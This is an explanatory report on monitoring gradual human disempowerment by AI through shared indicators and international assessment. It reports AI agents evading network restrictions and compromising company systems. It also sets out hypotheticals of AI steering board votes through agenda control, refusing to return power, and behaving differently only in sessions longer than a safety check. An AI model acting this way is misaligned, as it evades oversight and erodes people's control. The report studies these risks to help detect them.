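# Detecting slow loss of human control to AI through shared indicators and periodic international assessment

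## What slow loss of control means and why countries might monitor it together

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that people could lose their say over the future through many small changes that each seemed reasonable at the time, without anyone deciding to give up control. For example, a bank might let AI approve loans, and a ministry might let it draft regulations.

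If people can lose influence in this way, they need a way to notice the combined loss. One suggestion, borrowed from climate policy, is for countries to agree on what to measure, produce the figures in the same way, and ask scientists to review the evidence regularly, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate evidence for governments.

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about where present incentives lead. Kulveit and colleagues support it with economics, history and reasoning about competition, and they list measurement among the work still to do. They presented a conference version later in 2025 as a position paper, a format for arguing a view.

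### The argument for a gradual loss

Economies, governments and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these systems have always needed people to run, which leads them to serve people without anyone intending it. Firms, for example, needed workers and customers. In the United States, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too.

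Governments similarly depended on people as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, and this need pushed rulers towards institutions that answered to more of the population. Mass schooling and wider political rights came partly from the demand for skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Dependence on people also checked culture, though more loosely. Ideas spread only through people, so beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others.

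AI could remove the need for human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know which sum to do. A system that can both choose the sum and do it leaves displaced workers with less other work to move into. If that happened across most work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income, and households would matter less as customers. A government that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or to worry about displeasing them.

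The nearest existing case is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded largely by oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its people. Such governments can act more independently of their citizens. The comparison supports only part of the claim, though, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. No government has ever been able to do without human staff, so there is no direct historical evidence of how one would behave if it could.

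People might allow this because each step of delegation benefits those who take it. A firm whose managers check every AI decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival whose managers do not. Governments face the same pressure from rival states, above all in defence. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage, make social contributions and follow safety rules, but they have few equivalent costs when they use AI. Expectations can also speed up the process. If students and employers think that AI will take over a profession, they stop paying for training in it, and some years later there are fewer skilled people to choose instead of AI.

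Slow loss of control could start while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams won on speed or price even though their output departed from human values, economically and culturally important work would drift from those values while still being credited to people.

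The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so voters might rein in companies and public opinion might rein in the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this influence can also be harmful, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one of these areas can also create a problem in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, household finances would recover, but citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it, which would give the state leverage over them. Someone who tracked only household income would see the recovery and miss the state's added leverage.

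Slow loss of control is hard to measure because its milder form would look like good news. In this form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, perhaps amid fast growth, efficient public services and falling crime. In the extreme form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food even though the economy is nominally rich. The headline statistics that governments already publish would barely reflect relative disempowerment and would show absolute disempowerment only late.

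Culture may be even harder to monitor. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so a cultural drift caused by AI could feel like a change in what they want. The drift might then never show up in complaints, boycotts or elections. If that is right, opinion surveys would detect it little better, and a monitor would have to look at who makes and selects what people read and watch.

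Critics doubt that the drift would continue uncorrected, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. People can also hand over a task without losing influence over it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, their own agency erodes, they lose the realistic means of recovering it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own evidence. People who have delegated a decision may still be able to overrule it, replace the system, or revise the whole arrangement through their institutions. Counting delegated decisions would therefore be a poor measure of disempowerment unless someone also checked whether the delegation could be undone.

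### Sudden and slow loss of control

Most public discussion of "loss of control" is about something other than slow loss of control. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, announced a brief on loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel used the term for cases where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

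An incident earlier in the year prompted the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, got around network restrictions during training and tests at OpenAI. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. When the panel presented the brief, it described the incident as a warning about one possible route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions.

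An incident of that kind involves particular systems and specific dates, so investigators can compare what the agents did with what their operators wanted. Gradual disempowerment does not require any system to misbehave, so it gives investigators no such starting point.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. The definition concerns what people can get done and does not mention machines. On this account, people can lose control over their circumstances without any AI gaining it, and a society might in principle keep control without directing every AI system.

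Every AI system could do what its operator asked while people collectively lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues make this claim explicitly, and one of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, defended it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. If ten thousand companies each installed a hiring system that ranked applicants exactly as the company specified, a tester could examine any one system, find that it follows instructions and reports honestly, and pass it. The test would not show that human recruiters across the labour market had stopped choosing who works where, or that no one could now change the pattern without rebuilding ten thousand personnel departments.

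Tests of single models remain necessary for detecting sudden loss of control. Slow loss of control depends on how a whole society uses its AI systems, so only data about that use can reveal it. Each can also make the other worse. A country that had come to rely on AI for its payments or hospitals would suffer serious harm if it switched off a system that misbehaved.

### Why monitor across borders

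The case for monitoring loss of control jointly starts with competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those with the most disempowered populations. A country that holds back loses those benefits and still has to live in a world that the others shape. Countries could gather much of the evidence without a treaty, because a national statistics office can count what its own country's welfare offices, courts and tax authorities delegate to AI.

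In an example with invented numbers, two countries each consider handing most of their administration to AI. A country that does so gains 3 units of economic benefit, but its people lose 2 units of influence. The other country's people also lose 2 units of influence, because their firms and officials now have to keep up.

| | The other country holds back | The other country delegates |
|---|---|---|
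| **This country holds back** | 0 | −2 |
| **This country delegates** | +1 | −1 |

In this example, each country is one unit better off if it delegates, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and end up at −1, when both could have been at 0 by holding back. Nobody has measured the real quantities, and if the spillover between countries were small enough, delegating would no longer leave both worse off. A promise of mutual restraint is worth little if neither government can check that the other is keeping it. Monitoring would make that check possible, although it would not change the payoffs.

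The other reason for countries to monitor together is that the supply of AI is concentrated in two of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel found that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A ministry that buys such a system can count how often its own staff use it, but its records will not show that hospitals and banks in thirty other countries rely on the same model, or that the supplier has just changed the model for all of them at once.

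When presenting its September brief, the panel made the related point that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel was talking about misbehaving agents, but the point applies at least as strongly to a slow loss of control that produces few incidents and leaves evidence spread across many institutions.

Joint action has political support at the top of the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments in July 2026 that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have in the outcome (UN News, 2026). It is less clear whether governments would share the necessary figures. Those with the most advanced AI have the most to disclose. Armies and security services, which are central to the argument about states, are the least likely to open their records, and the UN panel's mandate covers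 only the non-military domain.

### From a quantity to a response

A hypothetical welfare office uses AI software to help decide who receives housing benefit. At first, the software reads each application and suggests an answer, and an official studies the file and decides. A year later, busy officials open the file only when a suggestion looks odd. Then the office lets the software settle routine claims alone, and officials see only the appeals. After five years, most of the staff who knew how to assess a claim have left. Applicants get answers faster, and the software does what the office asked of it.

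The office manager could describe all of this from memory, but a monitoring system would need six linked parts to detect the same change in thousands of offices across dozens of countries.

| Link | What it involves | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What people ultimately want to know | How much influence people keep over who receives benefit |
| Indicator | A number that someone collects repeatedly, by a fixed method, to follow something that nobody can observe directly | The share of claims that the software settles before any official opens the file |
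| Comparable statistic | A figure that different countries produce with the same definitions and methods, also called a harmonised statistic | All countries apply one rule for what counts as a claim that AI settled |
| Assessment | Appointed experts judge what the evidence shows and how certain it is | Experts ask whether a rising share means lost influence or only quicker handling of simple claims |
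| Warning | An indicator reaches a trigger, a value agreed in advance that obliges someone to investigate or act | The share passes the agreed value |
| Response | Someone with authority decides what to do | The ministry restores human review, trains new assessors or accepts the change |

The indicator in this example is a proxy, meaning it measures something related to influence because nobody can measure influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many candidates, from the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes to the complexity of legislation. If a proxy is weak, conclusions drawn from it are unreliable. For example, if the office had still required an official to approve each claim, and officials had approved every AI suggestion unread, the share of claims settled without them would be zero even though AI was in effect deciding every claim.

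Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and in their terms most of this chain is sensing. They list bias, too little detail and lagging indicators among the ways sensing fails. Lag is a particular worry here. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but by the time it exists it may be too late to use. The welfare office, for example, can reverse course most easily while it still employs experienced assessors. If the ministry received an accurate figure two years after they left, it would still have to train their replacements from nothing.

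## What exactly should be measured

Proposed proxies for human control range from national statistics, such as AI's share of the economy, to formulas for how many goals one person can still reach.

### The first list of candidates

Kulveit and colleagues suggested separate figures for the economy, culture and the state. Five are specific enough to collect, at least in principle. The difficulties in the last column are not from their paper.

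| Proposed figure | What it would follow | A difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP, separate from both labour and capital | How much of the economy's income AI earns | Existing accounts count an AI company's profit as capital income |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Who steers companies | Someone has to define "major" and "mainly" |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems spend without a person's approval | Restocking a warehouse within a fixed budget looks the same as choosing what to invest in |
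| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can still understand the law | People also write complicated laws |
| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates | Who produces culture | A person may have directed the work closely |

They also wanted to track people's relationships with AI, AI's role in courts and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Because a loss of human control in one area can spread to another, they included the links between areas, such as AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

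Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack external reference points for judging how well many of these systems serve people. For example, a statistician who found that AI wrote 40% of a country's most-read articles would have no way to tell whether people's influence over culture had fallen by 40%, by 5% or not at all. Gradual disempowerment could also distort elections and opinion surveys, the most obvious reference points. They also leave open where the tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence.

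A usable measure of "human control" would have to specify who has control, over which decisions and at what level. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree that depends on who has it and at what level. In the welfare office, for example, an official can lose control of individual claims while the ministry keeps control of the rules, and neither fact shows whether claimants have any say.

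### Counting who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the US policy research organisation RAND, start from particular decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together, to model decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is a group of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree, and it is minimal if it needs every member. On a five-person board that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three would be enough.

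The model has three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions records which groups can settle a matter.
- Minimal coalition size is the number of participants that such a group needs.
- The composition of minimal coalitions records how many of those participants are people and how many are AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux argue that the same metrics can apply to many kinds of institutions, because boards, ministries and armies all have some way of making decisions.

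In this model, AI can reduce people's power in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. If a five-person board shrinks to three, two people can settle everything. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision power of their own. If the board keeps all five people but adds two AI members, a majority takes four of the seven votes, and only 5 of the 35 possible groups of four are all human. In agenda control, AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

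The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Social choice theorists had already studied this structure. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that if only one minimal coalition exists, the winning coalitions are that group and every larger group containing it. Nobody outside the group can change a result, and if the group has one member, that member is a dictator. Moon and Boudreaux propose that monitors track how far an institution is from this end state. Monitors would also need to check who belongs to the coalition, because a jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition too, made up of all the jurors.

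### A board that replaces its members one at a time

In a hypothetical company, a five-member board decides by majority and replaces its human members with AI systems one by one. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are always ten winning trios.

| AI members | Human share of seats | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
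| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement lowers the human share of seats by 20 percentage points. The number of all-human trios, which can decide without any AI, falls much faster at first, from 10 to 4, then to 1 and 0. After the third replacement, the three AI members can decide alone, although people still hold 40% of the seats. Someone who tracked only seats would miss the importance of the third replacement and underrate the first.

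Even within the model, only the count of all-human trios shows the early drop. Minimal coalition size stays at three throughout, and the average human share of a trio always equals the human share of seats, so it declines just as evenly.

The result also depends on the voting rule. If the board needed four votes out of five, people could no longer decide alone after the second replacement, but the AI members could not do so until the fourth. In between, each side could only block the other. People would have lost control without AI having gained it, a possibility that Chin and colleagues also describe.

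The AI members might also be copies of one AI system that always vote alike. Under majority rule, two copies would need only one human ally to win, while all three people would have to agree to defeat them. Three copies would decide every vote, and if they count as one participant, the board has reached the model's end state. Five independent AI members would still form ten different minimal winning trios, so the board would formally be far from that end state even though no person had a vote.

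### What the coalition count misses

Coalition counts show who holds the votes, but not whether the voters use their own judgment. If five human directors approved every AI-drafted proposal unread, as the welfare officials might, all ten trios would still be human and the board would score as fully under human control. Measuring how often people approve AI output by reflex requires evidence of how reviewers behave.

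An AI system can also control the agenda without changing the count. In another invented example, five human directors choose between sites A, B and C for a factory. Two of them prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. In direct votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI system that shortlists two sites for the board can therefore get any of the three results. It gets A by sending A and B, B by sending B and C, and C by sending A and C. The count stays the same because the directors still vote freely and all ten trios that could form a majority are still human.

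In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. RAND was then developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

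### Heavy use can leave people in charge

Most of the figures on Kulveit and colleagues' list rise as people use more AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a company's code, its programmers may still decide what the software does, and many people would welcome the help. The objection applies less to coalition counts, which record who can decide rather than how much work AI does.

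An AI assistant can take over part of a task and still leave the decisions to a person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer faced a real choice. A language model estimated how predictable each stretch of code was, so the assistant did not need to know what the programmer wanted to build. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

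The study was small, and people may like an assistant that does not give them more control. Its results still show how easily someone could misread an indicator. A monitor that treated frequent acceptance as a sign of lost control would have given the worse score to the assistant built to leave important choices to people.

### What interviews can add

The post suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews with users. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what users would say in such interviews. The team, which included Google researchers, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Participants consistently said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives.

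Failures did little to change this. A chatbot failed to produce one business owner's investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere, including in leaving a religious cult. Fewer participants reported gains in dealing with large institutions, and a German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. Beacock and colleagues warn that a stronger sense of agency may not bring structural power or lasting ability.

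Interviews can thus separate welcome uses of AI from unwelcome ones, but they record how much control people believe they have, not how much they actually have. *Active Inference* (2026) formally distinguishes subjective empowerment, which depends on what a person believes their actions will do, from objective empowerment, which depends on what those actions actually do. The two differ when the person's beliefs are wrong.

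Some evidence suggests that people's ratings of AI conversations can be higher when the risk to their judgment is greater. *Who's in Charge?* examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over a personal decision. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind more often than to conversations in general. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Follow-up interviews months later might reveal such regrets, which a rating at the end of a chat would miss.

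The post also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind has more control than one who generates many pictures and picks the best. Such a test would not depend on how people feel about AI, but someone can predict a decision perfectly and still be unable to change it.

### Formal measures of power

The post also recommends trying formal measures. The best known is empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Someone in a lift with eight buttons for eight floors has three bits of empowerment, because three yes-or-no choices distinguish eight outcomes. Assessors can calculate this without knowing which floor the person wants. The weakness, as the post points out, is that a person could have high empowerment without knowing how to use it, for example if an AI handed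 them a remote control to the universe without saying what the buttons do.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. They then combine the goals into a single score for individual power:

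I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. The sum inside the brackets is roughly the effective number of goals within reach.

Suppose a person can reach any of four goals with certainty. The sum is 4 and the person's power is 2 bits. If an unreliable AI system then halves each chance to 0.5, each goal contributes 0.25. The sum falls to 1 and power falls to zero bits, the same as if the person could reach only one goal with certainty.

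The measure uses goals that people might have, so it does not depend on what they currently want. If an office abolished appeals, the score would fall even if applicants had stopped wanting to appeal. This gives some protection against cultural drift in people's preferences. But someone still has to choose the goals, and a list with twenty kinds of shopping and one kind of voting would give a misleadingly high score to a population of obedient consumers.

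These measures can disagree. Suppose someone rewires the lift so that every button leads to a wrong floor, and passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want. The buttons still lead to eight different floors, so empowerment remains at three bits, but nobody arrives where they wanted to go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this result and concludes that only measures of whether people attain their goals can give positive guarantees. In the paper's simulations, the attainment score, empowerment and a third measure, of how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal, agreed on the best situation about half the time.

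Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer something closer to a practical indicator. An operator could use interaction logs to compare how often people who pursue a goal achieve it with how often it would happen by chance. If 70% of the applicants who sought a correction to their file got one, and 10% would have got one anyway, then applicants had some influence over their files. However, the log would have to record what people wanted, and it would miss applicants who never learned they could ask for a correction.

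When someone takes the measurement matters too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves, whatever an AI adviser says. In his model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It grows with use and fades with disuse:

next reliance = (1 − fading rate) × current reliance + growth rate × (1 − current reliance)

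With an invented growth rate of 10% per round and a fading rate of 5%, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round and about 54% after ten. Reliance then levels off at two thirds. An inspector who checked only after the first round would miss most of this change. Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything the person could do anyway, more reliance never increases this kind of power and may reduce it. In one of his examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to build up reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. A safety check that used short sessions would therefore pass a system that behaved differently in longer ones.

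Monitoring a country would require combining many people's scores. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an AI that helps one person can reduce another's power, so a survey of satisfied users could miss those who lost out. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores with a formula that gives more weight to people with little power. With its inequality setting at 1, two scores of 2 bits combine to 1, while scores of 3 bits and 1 bit combine to about 0.68. Countries would have to agree on how much weight to give inequality, which is a political choice, before they could compare results.

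Their formula was not designed to compare countries. If everyone in two countries had the same power but one country had twice the population, the larger country would score one bit lower, so statisticians would first have to adjust for population. Using the formulas also requires a model of people's possible goals, actions and outcomes, which no government has for a whole society. At present, the formulas are more useful for exposing flaws in simpler indicators than for producing national figures.

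### Whether people can take decisions back

Oberman gives the example of a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can then no longer find the route alone, which he counts as a loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* concludes of a similar case that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill, though not necessarily any power. Whether the lost skill matters depends partly on what happens when the tool fails or its owner changes it. A driver who could relearn the route in a few days has lost little, but a shipping company whose last trained navigator has retired is in a worse position, even if both follow their screens equally closely today.

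The difference between them is reversibility, the ability to reverse decisions. Control as Chin and colleagues define it already includes reversibility, because people must be able to set new goals as well as achieve their present ones. In the sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people can no longer reverse decisions. To judge whether a low score for influence in one year might reflect a permanent loss, a monitor would also need to know how people could recover, and how quickly.

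In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems already in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and AI might be so deeply embedded in institutions that removing it would be very costly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and forums for discussion needed to do so.

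The invented board shows why the ability to take back control needs a separate measurement. Suppose two companies each have three AI directors and two human ones, so neither board can form an all-human majority. In the first company, shareholders can dismiss the AI directors at the next annual meeting, and experienced people are ready to replace them. In the second, any change needs the board's consent, which the AI majority can refuse, and the people who understood the business have left. A coalition count gives both boards the same score, even though only the first company's shareholders can still take back control.

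Reversibility is harder to measure than votes because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A ministry's lawyers can read a contract to confirm that the ministry is allowed to stop using an AI system. But the ministry would have to switch the system off for a while to find out whether its staff could process claims without it.

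## Counting the decisions that AI makes or shapes

A ministry can test whether it could manage without AI only where it already relies on AI, so a monitor must first find those places. The obvious way is to measure how much work and how many decisions people have handed to AI. The available data range from national accounts, which describe a whole economy with one percentage, to logs of single chatbot conversations. Finer data show more about who decided what but cover less of society.

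### Labour's share of income

If AI replaced workers on a large scale, less of a country's income would go to employees. In the third quarter of 2026, US employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income earned from production), according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first full year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5%.

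It is hard to blame AI for most of the decline in workers' share of US income. The official series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, shows that the share fell from a peak of 58.4% in 1970 to 56.6% in 2000 and 52.2% by 2014, eight years before ChatGPT came out. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

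Rising prices can also lower labour's share. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) explains that the share falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. Suppose a firm sells its output for $100 and pays its workers $50. If it raises prices by 4% and leaves wages unchanged, labour's share drops from 50% to about 48% without any automation.

Statisticians also measure labour's share in more than one way and revise their figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a different measure, put the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000, as Popular Information reported. In the Commerce Department's series, the figure for 2024 was 51.9% as of December 2025 and 51.4% after a revision that FRED published in September 2026. The revision was as large as the fall from 2024 to 2025. If a government had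 set a trigger at 51.5%, the 2024 figure would have crossed it only after the revision.

Long (2026) argues in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that wages and salaries are only one part of national income, so they cannot show who benefits from growth. They are an even weaker guide to who makes decisions, because officials who approve AI suggestions without reading them are still paid.

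### Surveys of businesses

Statistics offices also ask firms whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses.

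The results depend heavily on whom the survey asks and how. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that adoption had grown by 68% in the year before the change, but that trend can't simply be extended across the new wording. The paper also compared surveys of firms and individuals. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms reported using AI, while 41% of people in the survey of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

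Part of that gap comes from the difference between counting firms and counting people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when larger employers counted for more. It also found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. A manager who answers "no" when asked whether the firm uses AI may therefore have employees who use it throughout the day.

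A bakery that drafts its menu with a chatbot and an insurer that lets AI reject claims would both answer "yes" and count once each. The working paper also reports that 66% of the firms that used AI relied on it only to augment tasks, and that only 2% of firms reported a related fall in employment. But the firms described themselves, and a manager may sincerely call a tool an aid even when staff follow all its suggestions.

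The surveys are more useful for advance notice, because the Census Bureau also asks firms whether they plan to use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that adoption had matched that by the end of June. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study. Firms' predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

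### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments can be more specific than a survey because they can list the systems they run. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, and British departments publish records in a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A British record includes the system's owner, purpose and data. The template also has fields for how the tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, what a person reviews and how someone can appeal, so it comes closer than any business survey to recording who decides.

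Registers depend on officials to report their own systems, and many have been slow to do so. The British government announced in February 2024 that registration would become compulsory for central departments. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement. Departments then published a batch of records in December. Anyone using the number of entries to measure government automation would have mistaken this increase in reporting for a sharp increase in automation.

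An auditor could estimate how complete a register is by checking it against a separate list, such as government contracts for AI software. If the auditor picked 100 of these contracts at random and found 40 of the systems in the register, the register would cover roughly 40% of purchased systems. Neither list would include software that officials built themselves or free chatbots that they use.

Even a complete register would count systems, and one system may make ten decisions a year or ten million. A chatbot that explains parking rules counts as one entry, as does a model that ranks every benefit claim in the country. Decisions could be counted only from the field on frequency of use, and only if departments filled it in with numbers.

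### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see how people use their products without asking users. Anthropic publishes its analyses of Claude use as the Anthropic Economic Index. A language model sorts samples of conversations by how the user and Claude worked together. It labels a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. It uses the label augmentation if the user learns something, develops the work together with Claude or asks for feedback.

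Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition of the index that the balance on Claude.ai, its consumer product, has reversed twice. The August figures below are calculated from the changes given in that edition.

| Month | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | about 49% | about 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Augmentation had risen slightly again by February 2026, according to the March edition by Anthropic (2026). The rise may reflect coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, the channel through which companies build Claude into their own software, rather than people taking work back from AI. Anthropic had found in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of the API were automated. When automated work leaves the chat window, the remaining conversations are more collaborative on average, even if nobody has changed how they work.

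Automation in the API figures fell sharply by February 2026, but by then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, a coding agent that splits one job into many small requests. The index labels each request as a separate task, so what it counted had changed along with how people worked.

For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat products, and about two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when producing the same kinds of output. For example, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session for the same task had one human prompt. Monitoring only chat would have missed this shift to products in which people delegate more.

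None of these labels reflects how much a decision matters. A request to translate a menu counts as automation, while a long conversation with Claude about whether to leave a spouse may well count as augmentation.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for personal conversations like that one. Two Anthropic researchers wrote it with two people who had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

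In one example, someone must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might state the facts accurately but pressure them into putting economic needs above a landscape they care about. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

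| Kind of potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers worked from summaries of grouped conversations to protect users' privacy. When checked against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a model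 that rated every moderate case as mild would pass it.

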